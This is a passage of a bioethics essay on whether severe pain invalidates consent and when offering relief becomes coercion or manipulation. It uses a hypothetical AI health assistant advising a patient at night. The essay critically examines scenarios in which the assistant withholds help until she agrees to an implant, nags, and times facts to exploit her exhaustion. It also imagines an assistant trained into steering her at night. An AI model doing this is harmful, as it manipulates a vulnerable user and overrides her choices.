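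The argument would invalidate far too many medical decisions. Someone with a broken leg could not validly consent to morphine, and women could not consent to epidurals in active labour, when they most want them. Refusals would be invalid too, so a patient in agony could not turn down an amputation. Doctors would have to ignore these patients' wishes and ask somebody else to decide, just when the patients knew most about how bad the pain was.

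A defender might limit the argument to lasting decisions, such as implants. Those decisions deserve more care, but Mara is in the same pain whether the assistant suggests a tablet or an operation. If her consent to the tablet is valid, then severe pain does not always invalidate consent, and something else must explain what is wrong with her consent to the operation.

### Whether circumstances can coerce

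Critics usually attack the second premise, on the grounds that the pressure has to come from somebody. Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009), in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*, argue that a decision is involuntary only if the influence on it meets four conditions:

- It is external, so it comes from outside the person.
- It is intentional, meaning that someone is trying to affect the choice.
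- It is illegitimate, because that person has no right to exert influence in this way.
- It is causal, so it actually makes a difference to what the person decides.

Mara's back pain fails the first three. It comes from her own body, and nobody is using it to get her to agree to anything. Appelbaum and colleagues accept that internal states such as fear and confusion can make a decision unwise or leave someone unable to decide competently. They treat this as a problem with the decision or the person's capacity, not as a lack of voluntariness. They cite a US Supreme Court case about a man who confessed to murder because hallucinated voices told him to. The court upheld the confession because he offered no evidence that the police had coerced him.

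They also reject Roberts's account by name. In their view, it assumes that each person has an authentic choice independent of everything influencing them at the time. They think that this does not match the law and that researchers could never apply it. Mara's case shows the difficulty, because her calm preference has causes too, including her brother's dependence and perhaps an easy month. It is hard to see why only the causes at work at night should make a choice inauthentic.

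The philosopher Alan Wertheimer also treats coercion as something that people do. On his account, one person coerces another by threatening to take away something the other has a moral or legal right to unless the other complies (Steel and Wendler 2022, *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*). *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People* gives a reason for limiting coercion to people and organisations. Only they have moral duties, so only they can wrong someone by breaking one.

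The most persuasive example that consent can still be valid comes from the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards, quoted in Wilkinson's *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* (2015). She imagines a patient who must choose between unchecked cancer and very unpleasant treatment. Nobody thinks that having so few options invalidates the patient's consent. Steel and Wendler make the same point about a patient who will die without surgery. She may feel that she has no real choice, but the surgeon does nothing wrong by operating.

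*Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* disputes that circumstances are so harmless, arguing that social circumstances, and the beliefs that come with them, can have a controlling influence on people who still have their self-control. For instance, someone might feel forced to join a clinical trial yet reason about it perfectly well. This describes many people in pain better than "incapable" or "free" does. Mara might be able to explain the stimulator to a friend and still feel that she has no choice.

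But a choice can feel forced and still give a doctor permission to act. Mara's pain, whatever caused it, matters a great deal to how much control she has over her life, but the cancer patient's example shows that being forced by circumstances does not by itself invalidate her consent to surgery.

### When somebody else makes the threat

The cancer patient's consent is not valid simply because her surgeon has done nothing wrong, as Millum's work on threats by third parties shows. He imagines a man who threatens to beat a woman unless she gives $500 to someone else, who knows nothing about the threat. The recipient still has the money when the woman escapes and asks for it back. It seems clear that he should return it, because her consent to the transfer was invalid even though he did nothing wrong.

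This makes the case of pain harder, because from the woman's point of view, a threat of violence is much like an attack of appendicitis. Each leaves her with only one sensible option. Mallary and colleagues (1986), whom Millum quotes, discussed a patient whose husband was coercing her into treatment. They argued for accepting her consent because his coercion was a fact of her life that she had to deal with, much as someone with appendicitis has to deal with abdominal pain. But someone who thinks her consent was invalid could use the same comparison to argue that consent in severe pain is invalid too.

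Millum explains the money example by saying that valid consent requires the person with the authority to make a decision to actually make it. By leaving the woman only one reasonable option, the man threatening her has in effect made her decision for her, which he had no right to do. Appendicitis also leaves a patient with only one reasonable option, but nobody has taken the decision away from her, which suggests that her consent can still be valid.

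A variation on the example supports this. Suppose someone with terrible toothache buys painkillers from a pharmacist at the normal price. Once the pain has gone, the customer has no claim to a refund, despite having been desperate at the time. If the pharmacist had seen the customer wincing and charged ten times as much, the customer would have a much better claim. The pain is the same in both cases, but in the second the pharmacist took advantage of it.

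It may still seem strange that the validity of consent depends on what caused the pressure. Wilkinson admits that the person's situation can look the same to them whatever the cause, and that they may not know what it was. He answers that valid consent is a moral idea, so it should not be surprising that it depends on whether someone has acted wrongly.

It may be right to help a victim even when someone else's wrongdoing contributed to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of American military doctors who amputated limbs to save lives after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. The doctors were right to operate on patients who agreed, whether the earthquake alone caused their injuries or builders who had ignored safety rules were partly responsible.

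Millum reaches a similar result by separating whether consent is valid from whether someone may act on it. He imagines a man who threatens to beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist cannot stop him, and the woman would much rather have the tattoo than the beating. Her consent is invalid, but the tattooist may go ahead, because that is what she and the tattooist would reasonably decide together if each took the other's interests seriously. If the tattooist could easily protect her in another way she would prefer, it would be wrong to use her fear to sell her a tattoo.

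Even if severe pain made consent invalid, doctors would not have to refuse to treat people who are in it. They could do what they and the patient would reasonably agree on. That would almost always include relieving the pain, and it would rule out pushing the patient towards one treatment when the doctor could easily offer another that the patient would prefer.

Radcliffe Richards has a blunter objection to denying people help because their consent is defective. In her example, which Wilkinson describes, parents agree to pay a ransom for their kidnapped child. Their consent is clearly coerced, but it would be absurd for the police to stop them paying for that reason, because the purpose of calling their consent invalid is to protect them. An assistant that refused to discuss pain relief with Mara because she was too desperate to consent would make the same mistake. The comparison is weaker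 for lasting decisions, because the parents will always want their child back, whereas Mara may not want the implant next week.

### Putting conditions on relief

Pain rarely makes consent invalid by itself, but it changes what other people may do to get that consent. The clearest example is making relief depend on agreement. Steel and Wendler use Wertheimer's account to explain when such a condition is coercive. Suppose a worker at a charity that provides free dinners for people in need refuses to feed someone who qualifies unless they bring a bottle of wine. This is coercion because the person already has a right to the meal. The same worker can invite an acquaintance to dinner at home and ask for a bottle of wine without coercing them, because the acquaintance has no right to that dinner.

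Suppose a nurse tells a patient in agony that she can have her prescribed painkiller as soon as she signs the form for an operation. The patient has a right to the painkiller whether or not she signs, so the nurse is coercing her, and her signature is not valid consent. The nurse is using the pain to force a decision, despite not having caused it. Appelbaum and colleagues would agree. They argue that a doctor may not threaten to stop caring for a patient who refuses to join a study, because the doctor has taken on a duty to look after that patient's interests.

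It is less obvious what an AI assistant owes Mara. Its maker might argue that she has no right to the assistant's help, so the company can attach any conditions it likes. Millum considers a rescuer who refuses to save a drowning man unless he signs over all his property. If the rescuer has a duty to save him, the rescuer is coercing him by threatening to let him drown. The assistant can find Mara the number of an out-of-hours doctor in a moment, at almost no cost to the company. If there is a duty to help people when it is this easy, the company cannot justify having the assistant withhold the number until she agrees to a referral for the implant.

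Other conditions are reasonable. Steel and Wendler point out that cancer patients have to attend appointments at set times and agree to necessary tests, and nobody calls this coercion. Before suggesting anything for the pain, the assistant might ask Mara whether she has new numbness or has lost control of her bladder, because these can be signs of an emergency. It needs her answers to advise her safely, and giving them does not commit her to any treatment.

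Offering help unconditionally can also make someone freer to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which researchers need volunteers for a risky trial, and some of the volunteers have no other way to get a life-saving drug. If the researchers give everyone the drug whether or not they take part, the volunteers can decide about the trial more freely. Similarly, someone who has already received help with tonight's pain can consider an implant without feeling that it is the only way to get through the night.

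Pressure can be wrong even without a threat. Appelbaum and colleagues give the example of a doctor who keeps urging a patient to join a study when the patient clearly does not want to. They think pressure is more likely to work when the patient depends on the person applying it. They also note that difficult circumstances can make deliberate pressure easier to apply and harder to detect. Mara has nobody else to ask at three in the morning. If the assistant brings up the stimulator five times in one night, it could wear her down as the staff wore down the patient in *Beausoleil*.

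Pain also affects when to ask for a decision. Etchells and colleagues advise doctors to postpone non-urgent decisions until they have treated the pain, and Roberts recommends treating symptoms such as pain before the patient makes more serious or lasting choices. Both assume that somebody is treating the pain, so an assistant that only told Mara to wait until she felt better would be leaving out the treatment part of the advice.

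Etchells and colleagues recommend the delay to reduce the effect of acute pain, which usually ends. Chronic pain may never go away completely, even with treatment, so if Mara had to be free of pain before agreeing to an implant, she might never be able to agree. It would make more sense to wait for an ordinary day, when she is in as little pain as she can reasonably expect.

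## When offering relief is persuasion and when it is manipulation

An assistant that withholds a doctor's number until Mara agrees to an implant is coercing her. Most of what an assistant could say to her about relief contains no threat, but some of it may still be unfair.

Medical ethicists often start from *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp with Nancy King, which places influences on a range from least to most controlling. Persuasion is at one end, where someone comes to believe something through reason and freely accepts it. Coercion is at the other, where someone faces an intentional threat they cannot resist. Manipulation is everything in between. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes this three-way division as the predominant one in bioethics. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,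 2018) quotes Faden and Beauchamp's example of an in-between case, in which a patient could refuse a drug but would find it awkward, and takes it mainly because the doctor will be upset if he doesn't.

In *Paternalistic persuasion*, Fleisje (2023) objects that this middle category is too wide because it includes not only deliberate lies but also a doctor's tone of voice and framing of facts, which may be unintentional and are perhaps unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. If all of this is manipulation, we learn little about whether something is wrong by calling it manipulation.

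Choosing a frame on purpose can be manipulative, although some people conclude that it cannot be, because doctors must frame the facts somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers them with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Passengers were bound to bump into each other, but that does not excuse him. Likewise, having to put the facts in some order does not excuse Mara's assistant for choosing the order most likely to make her agree.

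### Four messages to Mara

Philosophers have proposed several narrower accounts of manipulation, which give different verdicts on what an assistant might say to Mara. Suppose that about half of people like her get substantial relief from a stimulator (an imaginary figure), and that the assistant is steering her towards one. It might send any of these messages:

1. **The success rate.** Mara asks whether stimulators work, and the assistant replies that about half of people like her get substantial relief and about half do not.
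2. **The picture.** "Imagine waking up tomorrow with no pain at all, and walking to the shops without thinking about your back."
3. **The warning.** "You cannot go on like this."
4. **The timed fact.** The assistant sends the same success rate, word for word, but nobody has asked for it. It left the figure out of the afternoon's conversation and brings it up at three in the morning, when Mara is most likely to say yes.

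One idea is that manipulation *bypasses reason*. Taken literally, this would cover subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, which changes what someone does without their thinking about it. It would not cover any of the four messages, because Mara reads and thinks about them. If the idea instead includes every influence other than argument, it covers far too much. People who dress up for a job interview are trying to make an impression that one day's clothes can hardly justify, but few of us would call them manipulative.

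Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, more precisely define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The timed fact fits this definition well, because Mara can see the message but cannot see that the assistant had the same figure at two in the afternoon and kept it back. The usual objection is that a lot of manipulation happens openly, as when a teenager nags for a new phone.

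The philosopher Robert Noggle defended the *trickery* account in 1996. On this account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The picture of tomorrow is trickery because no surgeon can fit the device by then, and the device may only reduce the pain. The warning may also be trickery if it makes Mara despair about a pain that has always eased by breakfast. But this account has trouble explaining how nagging and sulking manipulate people, since they need not give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.

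Tactics such as nagging are easier to explain if manipulation is a kind of *pressure*, stronger than argument but weaker than coercion. A teenager who nags makes it tiresome to refuse. Repeatedly telling someone in pain "You cannot go on like this" can have the same effect. But few philosophers think that all manipulation is pressure, since a clever lie may involve none.

Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that people manipulate others either by deceiving them or by *playing on a supposed weakness*. Severe pain is a weakness in this sense if it makes Mara less able to resist. An assistant that chose its words or timing because she was less able to resist would be manipulating her, even if everything it told her was true.

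| Message | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Playing on a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The success rate | No | No | No | No |
| The picture | No, its purpose is obvious | Yes, it promises too much too soon | No | Yes, if the assistant uses it because she is desperate |
| The warning | No | Yes, if it causes unwarranted despair | Yes, especially if repeated | Yes, if the assistant uses it because she is desperate |
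| The timed fact | Yes | Doubtful, since the fact is true | Doubtful, since the pressure comes from her pain | Yes |

The accounts disagree most about the fact that was timed to reach Mara at a particular hour. Someone who thinks manipulation always involves a falsehood will say she has nothing to complain about, because she learned something true and useful. But she would probably feel used if she found out why she was told it then.

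Noggle has since tried to unite trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake (*Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, 2020). Trickery aims at a mistaken belief or emotion. Pressure works only if the target acts *akratically*, meaning against their own better judgement, like a parent who buys a phone just to stop their child's nagging.

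This account is hard to apply to Mara, because her judgement itself changes. At three in the morning she may sincerely think that the implant is the best choice, so agreeing to it would not go against her better judgement. Whether her judgement is mistaken may have no clear answer, since it partly depends on how much she values a clear head and a body without hardware in it. It is easier to ask why the assistant's method works. If hearing the success rate persuades Mara at night only because she is too exhausted to think about the half of patients who get no relief, the timing depends on her making a mistake. If she would weigh the figure equally well during the day, the assistant gains nothing by waiting until night.

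### Manipulation without a manipulator

Software can learn when to make an offer. Suppose a company trains its assistant to get more people to accept referrals, and the assistant comes to mention implants mostly at night because people accept more often then. Nobody at the company planned this or knows about it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses. We could say that manipulation needs no intention, that it does and so the assistant manipulated no one, or that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are careless, in that they use whatever method works without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. This describes the company's training method well, since it rewarded every yes equally, whether Mara had weighed the facts or was worn out.

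McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids?* sets aside whether AI systems have intentions and treats them as a technology that people use to persuade. The intentions that matter then belong to whoever supplies the system. This works well when a company decides what to promote, but less well for the night-time referrals, which nobody intended. Klenk's account covers both cases and also suggests who should have been more careful.

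Mara's decision alone doesn't show whether she was manipulated. The writer Sarah Skwire criticised two economists for being too quick to suspect manipulation when poorer people made choices the economists thought irrational. Giving way is not evidence of manipulation either. If Mara asks about stimulators, gets honest answers and decides to have one after all, nobody has manipulated her, even if her family is horrified.

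### Manipulating someone into keeping to a plan

An assistant could also manipulate Mara into refusing relief. Suppose she asks about opioids at night and the assistant, which has a record of what she said in the afternoon, replies with a harrowing story about addiction and asks what her brother would think. It plays on her guilt and fear to hold her to her earlier decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend's action seems justified overall, but finding an honest way to help her would still have been better. Manipulation can therefore be wrong to some extent even when it benefits someone and supports a decision they made freely.

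Many philosophers explain this by saying that manipulation undermines autonomy, but Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices. Massimo Renzo argues that this is the problem, because the manipulator makes the other person's ability to respond to reasons serve the manipulator's ends. On Renzo's view, the friend treats the woman's happiness as a goal but does not treat her as someone free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

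The friend's excuse is weaker in Mara's case. Returning to an abuser is dangerous, and the woman presumably still believes she was right to leave, whereas Mara may have changed her mind for a good reason. If the assistant frightens her out of asking, she loses the chance to find out whether a few tablets would be safe for her, and spends the night in pain.

### Convinced, or talked into it

Someone can use only honest arguments and still get an agreement the other person does not really want to give. Fleisje studied such agreements using video recordings of about 200 consultations at a Norwegian hospital. In ten of them, the patient was reluctant about the doctor's suggestion, and Fleisje describes three in detail.

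In one case, a doctor *recommended* a caesarean to a pregnant woman whose earlier surgery had made labour riskier, and left the decision to her. She chose the caesarean. In another case, a woman with bowel cancer had to choose between two equally effective drugs. She wanted the one that might cause diarrhoea, because she had heard that the other could leave people incapacitated by numbness. The doctor explained that there were ways to avoid severe numbness, and that diarrhoea could be very serious for someone with her medical history. The patient then said she felt the drug that could cause numbness was best. Fleisje calls this *convincing*, because her preference changed in response to the reasons.

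The third patient was about to have surgery for kidney stones. He wanted a general anaesthetic because he dreaded the needle for a spinal block and being awake during the operation. The doctor asked about his fears and told him that the spinal block was more common, and that he could have sedatives and pain relief before the needle went in. He still preferred the general anaesthetic. She examined him and said she thought the spinal block was worth trying. When he asked again, she replied that a general anaesthetic meant giving him so much medication that he would stop breathing, which was scary in itself. He hesitantly agreed to the spinal block.

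Fleisje uses *persuading* for cases like this, in which a patient consents while still preferring the alternative. This is much narrower than the usual meaning, and closer to what most people would call talking someone into something. Fleisje considers it paternalistic because the doctor puts her own judgement in place of the patient's preference, for his benefit. This wrongs him because the doctor treats what he wants as unimportant, and because he may end up with a needle in his spine that he does not want. Fleisje thinks the second wrong is often worse.

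None of the accounts of manipulation clearly explains what is wrong here. The doctor hid nothing, and Fleisje assumes that her reasons were medically sound. The doctor did put some pressure on the patient, but mostly by continuing to argue. Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's definition of rational persuasion, which McKenna discusses, helps to show what is missing. It requires that one person gives another only reasons, and that the other changes their attitude because they recognise some of those reasons. The doctor met the first requirement, but the second was not met if the patient agreed only to avoid an argument.

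It is often hard to tell which of these has happened. The woman with cancer also told her doctor that she would take the drug because the doctor had the experience, so she may have been trusting the doctor more than following the argument. The man with kidney stones may have cared more about safety than comfort, in which case he could sensibly agree to the spinal block while still hating the idea, as many people do with going to the dentist. Fleisje accepts that the line is blurred, and puts most of the blame on *trying* to override a preference. A doctor who means only to recommend something usually hasn't acted wrongly if the patient gives in out of deference.

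Suppose Mara writes, "Fine, book it." She may have learned that surgeons can remove a stimulator and no longer object to one, in which case the assistant has convinced her. Or she may still hate the idea and want the messages to stop, in which case the assistant has talked her into it. A third possibility, which none of Fleisje's patients illustrates, is that the pain changed Mara's mind before the assistant wrote anything. She would then really want the implant, for now, although nobody had given her a reason to. The assistant would have done nothing wrong up to that point, but her message would be poor evidence that its explanations had worked.

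### Whether good arguments can be paternalistic

The philosopher George Tsai argued in 2014 that even rational persuasion can be paternalistic. Fleisje sets out his three conditions. Someone who offers you reasons treats you paternalistically if they:

- act out of concern for you and distrust of your ability to look after your own good
- convey that you are not capable enough of finding or weighing the reasons yourself
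- take away an opportunity for you to engage with the reasons independently.

Suppose Mara starts to write that she has been thinking about the stimulator again. Before she can say what she thinks, the assistant sends eight accurate, well-sourced paragraphs in favour of it. She might have preferred to work out her own view first.

Seana Shiffrin takes the more common view that giving reasons is a sign of respect. In her example, a man asks an acquaintance to help him build some shelves, and the acquaintance thinks he should practise doing it himself. Shiffrin holds that refusing without explanation would be paternalistic, but that telling him why would respect his ability to reason. Fleisje replies that the example ends too early. The man might listen, remain unconvinced and ask again, and the acquaintance might still refuse. Her reasons would then have given his judgement no weight, much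 like the doctor's reasons for the spinal block.

Fleisje also doubts that Tsai's conditions suit medicine, since Tsai was writing mainly about people such as friends and spouses. A doctor who believes she knows more about anaesthetics than her patient is usually right, and need not distrust him in an insulting way. Patients often need help with medical reasoning, and giving it deprives them of nothing. Faden and Beauchamp go further and argue that failing to try to persuade a patient can be blameworthy when there is a medical need.

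These replies are convincing about the first two conditions. If Mara believes that surgeons can never remove a stimulator, it would be strange to leave that belief uncorrected out of respect for her independence. The third condition matters more for an AI assistant than for a doctor. A doctor has to leave for another patient, which gives the first one time alone to think, while an assistant can answer every doubt within seconds for as long as Mara keeps typing. McKenna mentions a related worry that the force of an argument is hard to separate from the power of the person giving it. At three in the morning the assistant is Mara's only adviser, so even a mild recommendation may be hard to resist.

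Tsai's argument therefore gives the assistant a reason to let Mara think, but not a reason to withhold its opinion. If she asked for its advice and it refused, it would leave her alone with a hard decision.

### Adding options and forcing a choice

The way an assistant presents Mara's options also matters. Valenti and Giacco (2022), in *Persuasion or coercion?*, reanalysed discussions from 36 focus groups, with 227 mental health professionals in nine countries. The groups had discussed stories about four ways of getting a reluctant patient to accept treatment: persuasion, appeals to the relationship, incentives and threats.

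In one story, a man with schizophrenia faces eviction. In the persuasion version, the clinician explains why medication and social contact are important. In the relationship version, the clinician, who has often helped him keep his flat, tells him how frustrating it is to keep helping someone who will not engage with treatment. In the incentive version, the offer is help applying for a new television. In the threat version, the team will help him avoid eviction only if he takes medication or regularly attends a drop-in centre.

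The professionals disagreed about which of these were coercive, and some thought even persuasion could be. Valenti and Giacco found that much depended on whether the professional presented the options as "and/or" or "or/or". With "and/or", the patient hears several possibilities and can choose one, combine them or ask for something else. With "or/or", the patient has to pick one of two opposed options, usually the treatment or something unpleasant. A Canadian psychiatrist described telling patients their choices and what each would require, and considered this encouragement. A British social worker described the more questionable kind as "Do this or, you know…"

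Mara's assistant could tell her that she can call the out-of-hours doctor tonight, ask about a different medicine, book an appointment to discuss a stimulator, or do all three. It could instead tell her that she must choose between the stimulator and more nights like this one. Everything the second message says about the device may be true, but the message hides her other options.

Sometimes there really are only two options, and hearing about them is useful. In one story, a mother with bipolar disorder might lose a visit with her daughters if she became unwell. An Italian psychiatrist argued that it was better for her to know this in advance. Other professionals also saw such warnings as information, and the choice of words alone cannot settle who was right. *Coercion, Power Relations, and the Expectations Patients Bring to Mental Health Treatment* (Khalid and Brendel, 2024) summarises a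 better test, suggested by the psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum. The test, which builds on Wertheimer's account of coercion, is whether the clinician is threatening to leave a patient who refuses worse off than some moral baseline. A truthful warning about an illness passes. A warning that the team will stop helping with the eviction probably fails, if helping is part of the team's job.

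The focus groups included only professionals, so they cannot show how patients feel when they receive these messages. Valenti and Giacco also found that professionals were rarely aware of these tensions in their everyday work. People who write an assistant's instructions could easily overlook them too.

### Accurate appeals to feeling

If the assistant avoids emotion altogether and gives Mara only numbers, it can leave out something important. In Read and Loewenstein's ice-water experiment, people who gave sensible pain ratings still underestimated how much they would want to avoid the pain.

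Something similar could be true of relief. After years of back pain, Mara may understand that a stimulator halves some people's pain but be unable to picture what she would do if hers were halved. She may have stopped thinking about long walks or sleeping until seven. If so, she lacks information that matters to her decision, and someone whose stimulator worked could supply it by describing an ordinary day. The ice-water experiment did not test this, since nobody in it had been in pain for years, but its results are a reason not to assume that a percentage is all she needs to know.

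Emotional appeals are also common in honest persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic smoking warnings, which are not obviously manipulative even when they give smokers no new facts. People who appeal to the Golden Rule ask someone to imagine being on the receiving end of an action, and it is hard to believe that this is always manipulative. On Noggle's trickery account, whether an emotional appeal is manipulative depends on whether the emotion suits the facts. For example, if a treatment helps half the people who try it, hope is appropriate but certainty is not.

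The problem with the picture of tomorrow without pain is its inaccuracy rather than its vividness. The assistant could correct it by describing a morning some months away, after surgery and recovery, when Mara's back still aches but she can walk to the shops. It would also have to describe the other half of patients, whose surgery fails. If it describes a successful patient on a sunny morning but gives only a percentage for failure, Mara will probably think much more about success. A fair description of failure might be a morning with the same pain, a scar and another operation to consider.

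"You cannot go on like this" is harder to make accurate. Mara has gone on like this for some time, and she is largely the one to judge whether she can continue. A friend might write it out of sympathy and then ask how to help, but if the assistant follows it with a link to book an implant consultation, it becomes a sales pitch. "This sounds exhausting" would show as much sympathy without telling her that she has reached her limit.

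### Five conditions for offering relief as a reason

An assistant's offer of relief is persuasion rather than manipulation if it meets five conditions: the offer is truthful, it is proportionate, its purpose is open, it presents the alternatives fairly, and the person can refuse it without losing care. Each condition needs refining, because a simple version would either allow some manipulation or forbid something harmless.

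*Truth* has to cover the impression a message leaves as well as its individual statements. A Croatian psychiatrist in Valenti and Giacco's study described a patient who reported depression but did not recognise his psychotic symptoms. The psychiatrist would offer a drug that treats both and emphasise only its effect on depression. Everything the patient heard could be true, yet he would not know what he was taking or why. The assistant would mislead Mara in the same way if it told her how often stimulators help but not how often patients need further surgery. If it instead gives her an out-of-date success rate from a source it had good reason to trust, it has misinformed her by honest mistake. Her consent may be less informed as a result, but the assistant has not exploited her pain to influence her.

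*Proportion* means giving relief the weight that its size and likelihood justify. If Mara mentions a possible sign of an emergency, such as new numbness, the assistant should urge her to get medical help at once, and again if she hesitates. This urging may well frighten her, but the fear suits the danger. A message that mentions the relief from a stimulator in every paragraph and the risks once at the end is out of proportion, even if it is gently worded. Andrew Oxman and colleagues, whom Fleisje cites, suggest that trying to change people's behaviour is easier to justify when the best option is more certain and the risk of choosing otherwise is greater. By that standard, an elective implant that helps about half of patients does not justify much urging.

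An *open purpose* is one that the assistant could explain to Mara without spoiling the effect of its message. If she asks at three in the morning whether stimulators work, it can explain that it is telling her the success rate because she asked. But if it had waited until then because she would be more likely to agree, or if a device maker was paying for referrals, explaining that would spoil the effect. The assistant does not have to announce every purpose. It might use short, calm sentences to help her through a moment of panic, and she would be unlikely to object if she found out why. Openness is also not enough, because an assistant that told her it would keep bringing up the stimulator until she agreed would still be wearing her down.

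To give Mara a fair view of the *alternatives*, the assistant needs to tell her about the options that a well-informed person in her position would take seriously, including changing nothing for now. Listing twelve treatments in one message would bury the two or three that matter, particularly if she is exhausted. A short list can also be unfair if the assistant surrounds the stimulator with options that nobody would choose. The list may need to include options she ruled out when calm, because silently leaving them out would make the decision for her. For example, if short-term opioids would be reasonable to discuss with a doctor, the assistant can mention them and remind her of her objection to long-term use.

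*Freedom to refuse without losing care* rules out the clinician's threat about the eviction. Hertzberg, Heggestad and Magelssen (2023) describe a harder case in *Blurred lines*, for which they followed home care staff in Norway on their visits. A patient they call Elliot lived in a dirty flat with no hot water, bath or toilet, and did not want anyone to clean it. Staff struggled to keep things clean while treating his wounds, and eventually told him he would lose their care unless he accepted help with housekeeping. Unlike a nurse who withholds a painkiller until the patient signs for an operation, they had a reason connected to the care, because a dirty room makes it harder to treat a wound safely.

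The condition should allow staff to refuse a task they cannot do safely, such as dressing a wound in a filthy kitchen, but not to withdraw their other help. They could still bring Elliot his medicines, or offer to treat the wound somewhere cleaner. Mara's assistant can likewise require answers to its safety questions before it suggests exercises, but it should give her the out-of-hours number whether or not she answers.

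People can also lose care in less obvious ways. Faden and Beauchamp's patient took the drug to stay on good terms with his doctor. If the assistant is warm while Mara shows interest in the stimulator and curt once she declines, she may learn to agree just to keep the only company she has at that hour. The assistant should keep the same manner whether she accepts or declines.

An assistant could meet all five conditions and still treat Mara badly. Suppose she has heard the facts and the alternatives, decided against a stimulator and asked the assistant to drop the subject. The next night, the assistant brings it up again with a new, sound argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments after the other person has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome, and concludes that this is excessive but does not seem to be manipulation.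 The assistant is ignoring Mara's reasonable request to be left alone, though it isn't exploiting her pain, and it should stop unless something important has changed.

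## Earlier wishes against wishes expressed in pain

An assistant that offers relief fairly still has to decide what to recommend. If Mara asks at three in the morning what she should do, it has to choose between what she wanted in the afternoon and what she wants now.

If Mara has decision-making capacity, the decision is hers, and she can overrule anything she said earlier. But her right to decide doesn't determine what a good adviser would tell her. A friend who fully accepted that right might suggest waiting until Thursday, or ringing the doctor at once. The assistant, like the friend, needs some view about which of her preferences to serve.

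### The case for the calm preference

The argument for following what she said in the afternoon goes like this:

1. Mara reached her calm preference by reflection.
2. It is stable, because she holds it most of the time.
3. It fits the rest of her life.
4. An adviser should serve a preference that someone has thought about, usually holds and can fit into her life.

The value of reflection depends on what a person knows and remembers. Mara had time to think about her brother and about keeping a clear head, but she was also relying on a false belief about stimulators and a memory of pain that may have largely faded. Like the people in Read and Loewenstein's study who had not felt the ice water, she may underestimate what she is agreeing to bear, even when she is calm.

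Whether the preference is stable depends partly on how often the pain comes. If Mara has two bad nights a month, she holds her afternoon view nearly all the time. If she has five a week, she spends a good part of her life wanting something else, and that wish is also stable in the sense that it returns whenever the pain does.

The best of these reasons is how well a wish fits with the rest of a person's life. Mara objects to opioids because of what she saw happen to her brother, and that objection probably affects other things she does, such as what she keeps in the bathroom cabinet. Her dislike of hardware in her body seems less connected to the rest of her life, so an adviser can reasonably give it less weight. But a wish for relief can also fit. If Mara has lost her job and most of her patience with her family because of back pain, she has long-standing reasons to want it gone, and she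 still has them at two in the afternoon.

Even if all this favours Mara's calm preference, it supports only advice, such as reminding her of what she cares about. The assistant would need a further argument to justify refusing to help her do something else.

### The case for the preference under pain

The opposite argument is shorter:

1. Mara knows at first hand what the pain is like.
2. She is the one who has to bear it.
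3. An adviser should serve the person who knows the cost and pays it.

At night she knows how bad her pain is better than anyone else does, and better than she did that afternoon. But she knows no more than she did then about how well stimulators work, and she may be wrong about how she will feel next month.

Which of Mara's selves is affected depends on what she is deciding. If nobody helps her tonight, her present self lies awake. The operation and recovery for an implant come weeks later, when she will spend many of her hours in a calmer state. She will also have more bad nights later if she turns down a device that would have worked. The argument is therefore strong for immediate relief but much weaker for a lasting decision made now. An adviser should generally start from her present wish about immediate relief, but look for a decision about an implant that she could accept both when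 calm and when suffering, since she will live with the result in both states.

### Binding oneself in advance

Mara might try to end the conflict herself. One calm afternoon she could tell the assistant to ignore anything she writes at night about opioids. Ulysses gave his crew a similar order. He had them plug their ears with wax, so that they could hear neither the Sirens nor his own pleas to untie him. (They could not have heard him point out a rock, either.)

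In a *self-binding directive*, a person consents in advance to compulsory admission and treatment in a future crisis. Since the 1970s, some ethicists and clinicians have promoted these directives for people with severe mental illness that comes in episodes. Someone with bipolar disorder, for instance, may refuse treatment during a manic episode and then spend months repairing the damage. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that, unlike an ordinary statement of wishes, a self-binding directive cannot be revoked in the circumstances it was written for.

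*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. The survey asked whether a care plan should stand even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 people with a bipolar diagnosis who completed it, 77% thought this was a good idea.

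Of the respondents, 565 gave reasons that the researchers could use. Of the 463 in favour of the care plan, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking. One described suicidal plans that return with each episode and feel like true desires, and said they were extraordinarily grateful afterwards to be alive. Of the 65 against, 26 regarded their thinking when ill as valid. One described mania as a happy, productive time that moved their life on in ways a hospital stay could not. Only about 6% of those on the mailing list responded, and people who already liked the idea of a care plan may have been keener to answer. But most of the 565 had been in hospital for their mental health at least once, so they were writing about a state they had experienced.

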